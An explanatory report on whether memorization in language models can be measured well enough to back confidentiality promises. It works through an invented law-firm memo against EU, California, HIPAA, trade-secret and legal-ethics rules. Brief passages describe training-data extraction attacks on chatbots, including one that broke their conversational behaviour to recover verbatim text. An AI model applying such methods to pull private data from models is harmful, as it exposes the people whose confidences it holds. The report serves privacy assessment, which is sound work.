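# Can memorization in AI models be measured well enough to support confidentiality guarantees?

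## How confidential text gets into a model and what it means for it to come back

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. The model can later reproduce some of that writing word for word, which researchers call memorization. This matters to lawyers, doctors and others who owe someone secrecy, because the writing that developers and businesses train on now includes private files and conversations. Whether anyone can measure memorization well enough to promise that a model won't reproduce a confidential sentence depends first on how the sentence gets into the model.

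### Weights, tokens and training

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. A large model has billions of them. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright by a computer scientist and a law professor, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. The network processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A separate procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the procedure always picks the most probable token, the same prompt always gives the same answer. Most chatbots pick tokens at random according to the probabilities, so their answers vary.

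The generation probability of a continuation is the chance that a model, given a prompt, writes exactly that continuation. It is the product of the probabilities of the continuation's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A law firm's memo to a client contains the sentence "the Halden settlement was 418,250 dollars". The secret is the figure, six digits that a blind guess would hit about once in a million tries. Suppose the model handles the figure as three tokens: "418", the comma and "250". Someone types "the Halden settlement was", and the model goes on to write a six-digit figure. If the memo was never in the training data, "418" is one of about a thousand equally likely openings, the comma is practically certain, and "250" is again one of a thousand:

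0.001 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

If a model has thoroughly memorized the memo, the three probabilities might be 0.6, 0.99 and 0.8. Their product is about 0.48, so the model would produce the true figure in nearly half of attempts.

The probability that a model generates a text verbatim is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, so it falls as the text gets longer. A passage of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has only about a 0.5% chance of being generated, whereas for a short secret the model has to get only a few tokens right.

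*SoK*, a survey of memorization (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), describes three stages at which text can enter the weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token of documents, mostly public web pages and books. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of prompts and responses, and real users may have written the prompts. In the last stage, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust it further. A law firm that trains an existing model on its own files is also fine-tuning it, and this is the most direct way for the Halden memo to reach the weights.

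The risk probably depends on the stage of training at which a model sees the text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that models tend to forget examples from early in pretraining unless the same text appears again, so they retain more of what they saw late. It also describes an experiment with code-writing models in which text memorized during fine-tuning mostly survived the rating stage, while data from the rating stage itself left little trace. A firm that fine-tunes a finished model on its most sensitive files adds them late in training, when the model may be more likely to retain them, though the findings about pretraining may not carry over exactly.

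Users' conversations are another source. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep the chats indefinitely. King has also warned, in an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that files uploaded during a conversation may be used for training too.

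Training terms differ by type of account. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, but it excludes business accounts by default. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer may give the company the entire conversation for training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let individual Claude users choose whether to allow training. Their data is stored for five years if they allow it and 30 days if they do not. The update excluded commercial services. So the Halden memo may be used for training if an associate enters it in a personal account, while the firm's business account would be excluded by default.

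### Where a confidential sentence can sit

Suppose the associate pastes the memo into a personal chatbot account. The system feeds the text to the model along with each new question in that conversation, but the model's weights do not change. If the figure appears in the next answer, the model is copying it from its input. This copying is a leak only if the wrong person can see the answer or plant instructions in the conversation. Researchers study that kind of leak separately from memorization.

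The provider probably also keeps a log of the conversation, and the firm may keep the memo in a document store that the chatbot searches before it answers. In both places the text is an ordinary record, which an administrator can find, delete or produce to a court. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a New York federal court in February 2026 ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude. That disclosure did not depend on a model having memorized anything. A chatbot's "memory" feature does not depend on memorization either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that such a system reads selected notes.

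A model can memorize a confidential memo only if someone trains it on the memo. Deleting a log that contains the memo removes that record but does not change a model already trained on it, because the weights have no row or file to delete. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that the weights hold statistical relationships, and in some cases these are strong enough to regenerate the original text.

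Developers describe this differently. OpenAI writes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2026) that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This is fair in that nobody searching the weights would find a sentence, but it is misleading about what can come out. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has run several of the best-known experiments, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced text that appears verbatim in its training data when given no meaningful input. The odds of this happening by luck are astronomically small. OpenAI also writes that it removes duplicate content "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", which would have little point if models could not repeat that data.

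### Memorization, extraction and membership

A model has memorized a text when it gives that text a much higher probability than it would have without training on it. The cleanest way to test this is to compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the text. The model trained on the memo gives the Halden figure, 418,250, a probability of 0.48, while the model trained without it gives 0.000001. Seeing the figure in an answer is not enough to show memorization, because the model could have guessed it by luck.

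Researchers call the formal version counterfactual memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it as follows, for a text x:

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

The score is any measure of how accurately a model predicts x. The averages run over many random selections of the training data and over the randomness of training itself. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorization, points out that both groups of models learn from the same kind of data, so any accuracy on x that comes from the other data cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of training on x.

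Retraining a large model once for every suspect document is so expensive that nobody does it. Xiong and colleagues describe the usual way to save money, which is to train a few models that each leave out a whole block of texts. Using only one pair of models is cheaper still, but the result is then affected by the randomness of a single training run. Most tests of commercial models have no retrained model for comparison and need a substitute.

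Cooper and Grimmelmann, with copyright in mind, instead define a piece of training data as memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. That definition suits a novel or a newspaper article, but it fits the Halden memo badly because the secret is three tokens long and the rest of the sentence is worthless. Hartmann and colleagues also stress that models memorize facts that can come out in many different wordings. The answer "Halden settled for a little over 418 thousand" would breach the confidence as much as a quotation would, but a test that looks only for the exact sentence would miss it.

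Memorization refers to what a model's weights hold, while several related terms refer to what the model outputs. Extraction is deliberately prompting a model to output memorized text. Accidental reproduction is when the model outputs that text although nobody was trying to get it. Cooper and Grimmelmann call any such output regurgitation, whatever the user intended. The client is equally exposed either way, but a test that considers only determined attackers may miss the innocent user who asks for a sample settlement memo and receives a real one.

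Membership means that a text was in the training data, and membership inference is an attempt to establish this from the model's behaviour. Hartmann and colleagues note that a successful inference shows that the model memorized something about the text, but not what. Even that can matter to a law firm, because proof that a memo about Halden was in the training files may reveal that Halden was a client. A text can also be in the training data without leaving a measurable trace.

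### Memorized text that does not come out

A model can memorize a text and still hardly ever produce it. If training had raised the probability of "418" in the Halden figure only to 0.02 and that of "250" only to 0.05, with the comma still practically certain, the generation probability would be one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the blind-guess rate, so the model would plainly have memorized something. Yet a user who asked once would almost certainly not see the figure, and would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the system always picked the most probable token and some rounder opening ranked above "418", this prompt would never produce the figure.

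Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much of Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code* had been memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. They split the book into overlapping passages, gave the model 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For comparison, they did the same with a Brown book released after the model's training data ended. Measured against that baseline, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3 percent of the novel had at least a 95 percent chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

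Some of the remaining passages would take far too long to extract this way. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, at a thousand queries a second, extracting a passage with a generation probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. But the calculation covers only one way of prompting and sampling, so it should not be taken as reassurance. They also mention another procedure that recovers low-probability passages with about as much computation as twenty samples.

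### Lower limits and upper limits

Suppose an assessor gives the firm's model the same prompt 10,000 times and the Halden figure appears in 200 of the answers. That proves the model leaks the figure, and anyone who uses this prompt has roughly a 2 percent chance of getting it per attempt. A successful attack sets only a lower limit on the risk, which may be far higher because someone else may find a better prompt.

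If the figure never appears, the assessor has learned that this prompt, used this many times, does not work, and the lower limit stays at the blind-guess rate. Access to the weights lets the assessor compute the generation probability exactly, without sampling, but still for one prompt at a time, and the number of possible prompts is practically endless. Hartmann and colleagues observe that measuring memorization through known extraction methods inherently underestimates it, because this approach assumes that no better method exists.

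New attacks can extract memorized text that ordinary queries miss. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that pushed chatbots out of their usual conversational behaviour and extracted up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as ordinary queries did.

Researchers often prefer lower bounds on memorization. Carlini has written that, in his work on image models, he set a strict standard for calling an image memorized because he wanted "a lower bound that's irrefutable" more than a best estimate of the average case. A lower bound is the right choice for someone who wants to prove that a model leaks, such as a plaintiff.

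A firm that promises confidentiality has to prove an upper limit on the risk that holds for any prompt and any method of attack, including methods not yet invented. The firm can keep the memo and every near-copy of it out of the training data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of its records. If the memo has to go in, the main candidate is differential privacy, a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on how much any one document can change the probability of any outcome. Neither approach can bring the risk to zero, because a model that never trained on the memo still guesses the Halden figure correctly once in a million tries. An upper limit for that figure would be "at most ten in a million, for any prompt", which cannot be proved by failed attacks, however many there are.

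## What privacy, secrecy and professional rules require to be shown

A firm that trains a model on the Halden memo can't reduce the chance of a leak to zero, so someone has to decide how small a chance is acceptable and who has to demonstrate it. Lawmakers, regulators and professional bodies have each decided this for their own purposes, and they almost always state their standards in words instead of numbers.

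Some privacy, secrecy and professional rules limit outcomes, so an assessor has to show something about the model itself, for example that it is very unlikely to reveal personal information. Other rules concern conduct, and a court or disciplinary body looks at what the firm did to protect the secret. A firm that took sensible precautions can comply with these rules despite a leak, while a careless firm can break them even if nothing leaks. Extraction tests and differential privacy are directly relevant to the outcome rules. Under the conduct rules they are one precaution among several, and often matter less than the contract with the AI provider.

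### Anonymous models under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identified or identifiable people but not anonymous information. In 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national regulators agree on common interpretations, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and regulators have to decide case by case whether anyone can extract it.

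A developer gains a lot by proving that its model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model if no personal data is involved in its operation. Even if the developer broke the law in gathering the training data, that should not make later use of the anonymised model unlawful. A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so whoever runs it needs a legal basis and has to respect the rights of the people whose data it contains.

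Under the test, the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface, must be "insignificant" for any data subject (the GDPR's term for a person whom data describes). The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not", must also be insignificant. This covers a user who innocently asks for a sample settlement memo and receives a real one. The EDPB also includes "probabilistic" extraction, so a developer can't defend a model by saying that it gives the true figure only some of the time.

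Regulators judge the likelihood by considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The EDPB's relevant factors include the uniqueness and precision of the training records, the setting in which the developer releases the model, the extra information an attacker could find, the cost and time of finding it, and the available technology. The word "insignificant" comes from the EU's Court of Justice, whose case law excludes a means of identification if the law prohibits it, or if it is practically impossible because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

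The Halden figure shows how much this leaves open. Suppose Halden is a person, because the GDPR would not protect a company's settlement as such. Suppose also that the model generates the true figure with a probability of one in a thousand and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other six-digit figures. Sending the prompt 10,000 times would then produce the true figure about ten times. The chance that any wrong figure appears even four times is roughly one in 2,400, so the true one would be easy to identify. That many short queries cost a few dollars, which is hardly disproportionate effort.

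Even ten in a million might be too high. In a million answers the true figure would again appear about ten times, and a typical wrong figure once. The attacker would probably spot the true figure for a couple of hundred dollars, provided nobody limited or noticed the queries. This calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, because real models favour round numbers, which would make the true figure harder to pick out. Still, a regulator can't tell whether a likelihood is insignificant from the probability per attempt alone. The regulator also needs to know how many attempts somebody can make and whether they could recognise success.

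### Weights, access and attack tests

A developer can filter a model's outputs to block anything resembling a settlement figure. The EDPB accepts that such measures may lower the likelihood of obtaining data from queries, but notes that they may offer no protection against someone who has the model itself. An assessment of anonymity should therefore also consider direct access to the weights. If the developer has published the weights, a filter on its own website provides almost no evidence of anonymity.

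Regulators may also accept different levels of testing depending on who can access the model. The EDPB contrasts a publicly available model, open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods, with an internal one that only employees can reach. A law firm that keeps its model on its own network has an easier case to make than a company that sells access to everyone. The firm still has to address accidents, because the EDPB wants the assessment to consider unintended reuse or disclosure of the model.

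The EDPB names five groups of attacks that tests might cover as of December 2024:

- membership inference, and attribute inference, in which the attacker works out a person's characteristics
- exfiltration, meaning the removal of data from the system
- regurgitation of training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to features of its training data
- reconstruction of training records

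The opinion also cautions that a developer claiming anonymity for a model that withstands the best-known current attacks has evidence only about those attacks. A regulator who follows the opinion should not accept clean test results as proof that the likelihood is insignificant. How much the results do prove depends on the number of attempts and their power.

Regulators should therefore also look at how the developer built the model. The EDPB's list covers the choice of sources, the filtering of personal data before training, and training methods that reduce identifiability. It introduces privacy-preserving techniques with the word "crucially" and gives differential privacy as the example. Neither the presence nor the absence of any item is conclusive. That is sensible for a regulator dealing with many kinds of model, but it leaves developers without a set of steps that is certain to be enough.

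The paperwork the EDPB would ideally like to see is more concrete:

- any formal assessment of the risks to the people concerned, or the decision that none was necessary, and the advice of the organisation's data protection officer if it has one
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, with the threat model behind them, that is, the assumptions about who might attack and how
- the ratio of training data to the number of weights, with an analysis of its effect
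- measures of the likelihood of re-identification, based on the current state of the art
- test reports stating who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, together with the results
- what the developer told the businesses using the model about the risks that remain

If a developer can't produce evidence of effective measures, the EDPB writes, a regulator could conclude that it has failed in its duty of accountability, the GDPR's requirement that an organisation be able to demonstrate its own compliance. This applies even if the model has never leaked anything. The European standard therefore covers the developer's conduct as well as the outcome, since the likelihood of a leak must be insignificant and the developer must also have evidence of its measures.

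When a business deploys a purchased model that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects regulators to check that the business appropriately assessed whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The assessment should be more detailed when the deployment creates more risk.

### What the draft guidelines add

The 2024 opinion referred regulators to guidance from 2014 for deciding whether data is anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026, would replace that guidance. The draft confirms that the likelihood of identification "does not need to be zero" but must be insignificant in reality. It gives three criteria for testing a dataset. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis and may still be found anonymous.

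**No Record Isolation** means that no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person. If only one former client in a file is a dentist who settled in March, that combination isolates the dentist's record.

**No Linkage** concerns connections between a record and other information about the same person. According to the EDPB, this criterion is likely to be met when the information is not recorded elsewhere and does not correlate with similar information recorded about the person in other contexts.

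**No Inference** means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it relates to one identified or identifiable individual. It is meaningful if it relies on the data under test, could affect that person's rights and interests, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the population.

The last criterion matters most for language models. The EDPB classes AI models as data that represents correlations between elements of the original information, and notes that prompting a model with additional information can elicit something new about a particular person. Record isolation and linkage suit tables better than billions of weights, though they would apply to any complete record that somebody extracted.

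To decide whether a conclusion really relies on a person's data, the EDPB offers a comparison. Let D be the original data, which includes everything about a man called John Smith, and let D′ be the same data with everything about him removed. Let A be the process that turns the original data into the supposedly anonymous version:

A(D) is the version made with John Smith's data, and A(D′) is the version made without it.

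If someone can infer a fact about Smith equally well from both versions, the fact comes from other people's data and the inference doesn't count. If the inference works only with A(D), the result relates to Smith. For a language model, A is the training process, and the test compares two models whose training data differ only in one person's data. This legal test makes the same comparison as counterfactual memorization, and under it the Halden figure's jump from one in a million to 0.48 would count as relating to Halden. Differential privacy also rests on comparing data with and without one unit.

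The legal and technical versions differ in how large a difference must be to count. A researcher can report any gap between the two models, however small. In a footnote, the EDPB describes a related test in which the data must change an observer's belief about the person significantly, enough that "an action could turn" on the change. Moving the probability of the Halden figure from one in a million to two in a million wouldn't change anyone's behaviour. The draft doesn't say where the threshold lies between two in a million and 0.48.

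Retraining is expensive, so an assessor will usually need the EDPB's alternatives, which are hard to use on a language model. Ideally, the assessor would trace how the inference arises, but this is difficult inside a neural network. Where neither tracing nor comparison is possible, for example because the original data has been deleted, the assessor can show that the inference could have come from general knowledge, which raises a rebuttable presumption. For a large model, this will probably require estimating what a model trained without the data would have predicted, which takes good matched controls.

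### Every individual, and every likely attacker

For data to count as anonymous, the EDPB requires the likelihood of re-identification to be insignificant for each person, though protection need not be equal for everyone. If the data fails this test and the organisation does not treat the personal and anonymous parts separately, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. It is hard to see how a model's weights could be separated this way, so one badly memorized client could bring the entire model under the GDPR. A regulator would learn little from an average extraction rate across ten thousand files. The assessor has to find the most exposed person, who is likely to have an unusual record or one that appears in the files many times.

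The EDPB also states that a re-identification technique can succeed even if it works on only one individual in a large dataset. In one of its examples, however, an entity infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets one right, but can only guess whose. That technique is not effective enough to violate the No Inference criterion. The same reasoning might apply to a model that gives the Halden figure once among a thousand equally plausible figures, but not once an attacker can repeat the query and count how often each figure appears.

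Who counts as an attacker depends on who could access the data. The EDPB says attackers may include, depending on the circumstances, rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. It warns against relying on attackers' lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change. It also doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal prohibition. Terms of service that forbid users to extract training data may support technical protections, but an assessor can't treat extraction as unlikely because of the terms alone.

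Re-identification usually gets easier as techniques improve, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make it easier still. It recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment, since anonymous data can become personal again. Evidence that a model is anonymous should therefore be dated, and should probably include a plan for repeating the tests.

The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that, under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. This approach follows the Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB. A model might then be personal data for a firm that has both the weights and the original files, but anonymous for a client who can only ask it questions. The exception is a company that only processes the data on someone else's behalf. For example, a cloud provider that hosts the firm's model on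 the firm's instructions has to take the firm's point of view, so it can't call the model anonymous if the firm couldn't.

An assessor may skip these distinctions between attackers and ask whether anyone at all could re-identify someone. The EDPB offers this as a voluntary, cautious option. It suits a model with public weights, because almost anyone could attack such a model. For an internal model, it would ignore restricted access, the main advantage of keeping the model internal.

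### Where the European rules stand in December 2026

According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. The final version may take a while. For earlier guidelines on a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, the EDPB (2026) closed its consultation on 31 October 2025, and its report on the 33 responses is dated September 2026. Until the board adopts a final text, an assessor can use the 2024 opinion as the current standard and the draft as a good indication of where the regulators are heading.

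The GDPR's definition of personal data has also been under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as a simplification of EU digital law (Inside Privacy, *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the change.

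The member states did the same. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026, and White reports that it keeps the existing definition. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that the governments want to let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", while giving people a right to object. Rudl also reports that they want the EDPB to advise on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

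The European Parliament has not settled its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Only then can Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a final text. On 19 November 2026 a coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, unions and companies was still urging lawmakers to drop the weakening of data protection, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement co-signed by LDH, the French human rights league. If the Council's text prevails, training on personal data will become easier to justify, but the test for calling the resulting model anonymous will stay roughly where it is, so permission to train a model won't show that it can't leak personal data.

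### Whether a model contains personal data at all

Hamburg's data protection authority took a very different view from the EDPB's. In a discussion paper of July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, it argued that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model holds fragments of words and statistical relationships between them, and that no fragment refers to a particular person. It also argued that a name in an answer might come from chance or from the prompt, and that attacks that recover training text may need so much effort that the law can disregard them. On this view, the GDPR covers training, prompts and answers, but nobody can require a developer to correct or delete anything in the weights.

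Hamburg is right that a model's weights contain no readable sentences, but this is weak support for its conclusion that they contain no personal data. An encrypted file has no readable sentences either, yet it can hold personal data. If Hamburg's conclusion were right, an assessor would have nothing to prove about the model itself and could concentrate on its answers. The EDPB replies that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that the link isn't apparent, and that software may be able to recover the link. The measurements also count against a blanket claim, since Cooper and colleagues found that one model had memorized most of a novel and could reproduce some passages word for word.

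The EDPB agrees with Hamburg that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, and that extraction requiring disproportionate effort doesn't count against anonymity. But Hamburg would treat such models as free of personal data as a matter of law, while the EDPB wants developers to show this with evidence for each model. The EDPB's approach is better because memorization varies so much between models and between documents, although it places a greater burden on developers.

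Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council's changes give more interpretive power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. The criticism is partly fair, since few models would pass if every assessor had to rule out attacks by foreign intelligence agencies. But the EDPB notes that not every attacker on its list is relevant in each case, and ordinary users can already disprove a bad claim of anonymity with a few thousand queries.

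California's legislature took a similar approach to the EDPB's in Assembly Bill 1008, which has been in force since January 2025 and amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. Under the amendment, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Read literally, this threshold is stricter than the European one because it refers to a capability and makes no exception for small likelihoods, so a model that gave a real client's figure once in a hundred thousand attempts would count as capable.

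That literal reading probably goes too far. A model that never saw the memo can output the figure by luck, and the legislature is unlikely to have meant to cover lucky guesses. The act has a separate category for deidentified information, which cannot "reasonably" be used to infer information about a particular consumer or be linked to one. A business that relies on this category must take reasonable measures to keep the information deidentified, commit publicly not to reidentify it, and bind recipients by contract. How the two provisions fit together for a language model is unsettled, so a careful assessor in California would report the capability and the likelihood separately.

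### Health records and the "very small" risk

US federal law has no general counterpart to the GDPR, so the rule depends on the kind of confidential information. In *Explaining de-identification*, Rijo (2026) describes de-identification as altering a dataset so that nobody can link its records to the people they describe, and says its purpose is more legal than technical. The most developed American version of de-identification is in the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them.

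HIPAA gives a hospital two ways to treat patient data as de-identified. It can remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and contact details, as long as it has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Or it can rely on an expert with knowledge and experience of accepted statistical and scientific methods. The expert must determine that "the risk is very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results that justify this conclusion.

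Expert determination under HIPAA resembles the European approach, and both require a written justification. But the expert considers only an "anticipated recipient", while the EDPB also considers unintended recipients and thieves. A hospital that releases a model to a single research partner under contract could satisfy the HIPAA wording and still need to do more to meet the European standard. If it publishes the weights, everyone is an anticipated recipient and most of the difference disappears.

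The US health department has declined to put a number on "very small". In its 2012 guidance, it says that no single numerical level of risk suits every case, and it describes experts who certify data for a limited period because technology and available information change. The European Medicines Agency, in its guidance on publishing clinical trial reports, recommends keeping the risk of re-identification at or below 0.09, about one in eleven. That figure is the chance of matching a record to a person, so it should not be applied to extraction, where a 9 percent chance per attempt of producing a patient's diagnosis would be far too high.

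The rule was written for datasets, so an expert who applies it to a model has to decide what "the information" is. If the hospital removes the identifiers before training, a model that repeats a note word for word repeats text that HIPAA already treats as de-identified. If it trains on raw notes, the expert has to assess the weights and faces the same difficulties as a European regulator. Removing the identifiers first is much easier to defend, but the removal has to be thorough, and a clinician's passing mention of a patient's unusual job may be missed.

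### Rules that judge conduct

The Halden memo is a lawyer's secret, and a business's secrets usually fall outside privacy law. American trade secret law protects valuable information that is not generally known, provided the owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", in the words of the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. In a lawsuit the owner has to prove this, but does not have to show that a leak was impossible. Judges consider measures such as passwords, restricted access and confidentiality agreements, and weigh them against the value of the secret.

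A business that pastes a secret formula into a chatbot whose terms allow training on the text will find it harder to prove that it took care to keep the formula secret, whether or not the model ever repeats it. Tests that fail to extract the formula would do little to help, because the business was careless when it pasted the formula. A business that trains its own model on the formula is in a better position, and a test report can help show that it took care before letting others use the model.

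Information that becomes generally known is no longer a trade secret, even if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, though the owner may still have a claim against whoever took it improperly. The federal act does not treat reverse engineering as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a competitor who prompts a public model until it produces the formula could argue that this is lawful reverse engineering. A business therefore has a strong commercial reason to measure what its model can reveal, even if the "reasonable measures" test does not require it.

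Lawyers are under a stricter duty. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case without consent, subject to exceptions, and requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access and inadvertent disclosure. Under the official comment on the rule, a lawyer who has made reasonable efforts does not break that requirement merely because a disclosure happens. What counts as reasonable depends on the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, and the cost and difficulty of adding them.

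ABA Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, applied this to generative AI. Its concern is largely memorization, though it uses the term "self-learning" for tools that train on what users type. Such a tool might later reveal one client's information to people working for another client, even inside the same firm. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before putting client information into a self-learning tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain the specific risks, the kinds of information involved and how others might use it. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who has.

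This rule is workable and needs no measurement. If the tool trains on the input, the lawyer asks the client for permission. But if the client asks how likely it is that someone else will see the information, the lawyer can say only that it's possible. A good extraction test would help the lawyer give a better answer. The ABA's opinion is advisory and state rules bind lawyers, so a firm should also check for local guidance.

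The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal law that forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. A promise is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that breaking a commitment not to train on customers' data could violate this law. A settlement with the FTC can also require a company to delete its models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos under such a settlement.

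The wording of a confidentiality promise affects how much evidence a company needs, because a company can promise an outcome where the rules require only careful conduct. A provider that says "we take reasonable precautions" has to show those precautions. If it says "your data can never appear in another customer's answers", it has promised an outcome for any prompt and any attack, and no existing test can support that if the data was used in training. Under the FTC's long-standing advertising policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and a company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the evidence that those words imply.

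### When the provider's terms settle the matter

A claim to confidentiality can fail before anyone tests a model for memorization. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect defence notes that a securities fraud defendant had drafted with Claude. In the federal courts of New York, the privilege covers communications between client and lawyer that were made to obtain or give legal advice and were "intended to be, and in fact were, kept confidential". Whoever claims the privilege must establish every element.

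Heppner failed on several of these requirements. Claude is not a lawyer, and he had used it without instructions from his lawyers. The judge also found, based on Anthropic's privacy policy, that the notes were not confidential. Under the policy, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, could use them for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The judge reasoned that a user who accepts those terms has no reasonable expectation that the conversation will stay confidential.

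Proof that Claude could never reproduce the notes would not have changed the outcome, because the policy gave the provider the right to read and share them. The terms weren't the only ground for the decision, so the case doesn't establish that a different contract would have protected the notes. Business terms that exclude training and limit disclosure would have removed one obstacle, and a lawyer's instruction to use the tool might have removed another.

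A firm should therefore read the provider's terms before commissioning any measurement, because bad terms can defeat a confidentiality claim that excellent measurements would otherwise support. If the terms are sound and the data has been used to train the model, what the measurements have to show depends on the relevant rule. The table quotes the threshold in each rule.

| Rule | What it judges | Threshold in its own words | Who must prove it | Any number? |
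|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB, Opinion 28/2024 | Outcome, plus documentation | Likelihood of extraction and of exposure through queries "insignificant" for any data subject | The organisation claiming that the model is anonymous | No |
| EDPB, draft Guidelines 02/2026 | Outcome | Likelihood of identification "insignificant in reality" | The organisation that anonymises the data | No |
| California Consumer Privacy Act, as amended by AB 1008 | Outcome | AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" | Not settled for models; a business relying on deidentification should expect to justify it | No |
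| HIPAA expert determination | Outcome, plus documentation | "the risk is very small" | A qualified expert, on whom the hospital relies | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Conduct, as long as the secret is not generally known | "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" | The owner of the secret | No |
| ABA Model Rule 1.6 and Formal Opinion 512 | Conduct | "reasonable efforts"; informed consent for self-learning tools | The lawyer must make the efforts; disciplinary authorities must prove a breach | No |
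| FTC Act | Truth of the promise | "unfair or deceptive" practices | The FTC must prove deception; the company needs a reasonable basis for its claim | Only if the company's promise contains one |
| Attorney-client privilege, as in *Heppner* | Confidentiality in fact and intention | "intended to be, and in fact were, kept confidential" | The person claiming privilege | No |

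## Testing whether a model will reproduce a document

If the provider's terms are sound and the confidential text is already in the training data, the assessor's first job is to try to make the model reproduce it. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a document and see whether it writes the rest. Researchers call this discoverable extraction because the tester already has the document and only needs to discover whether the model can complete it.

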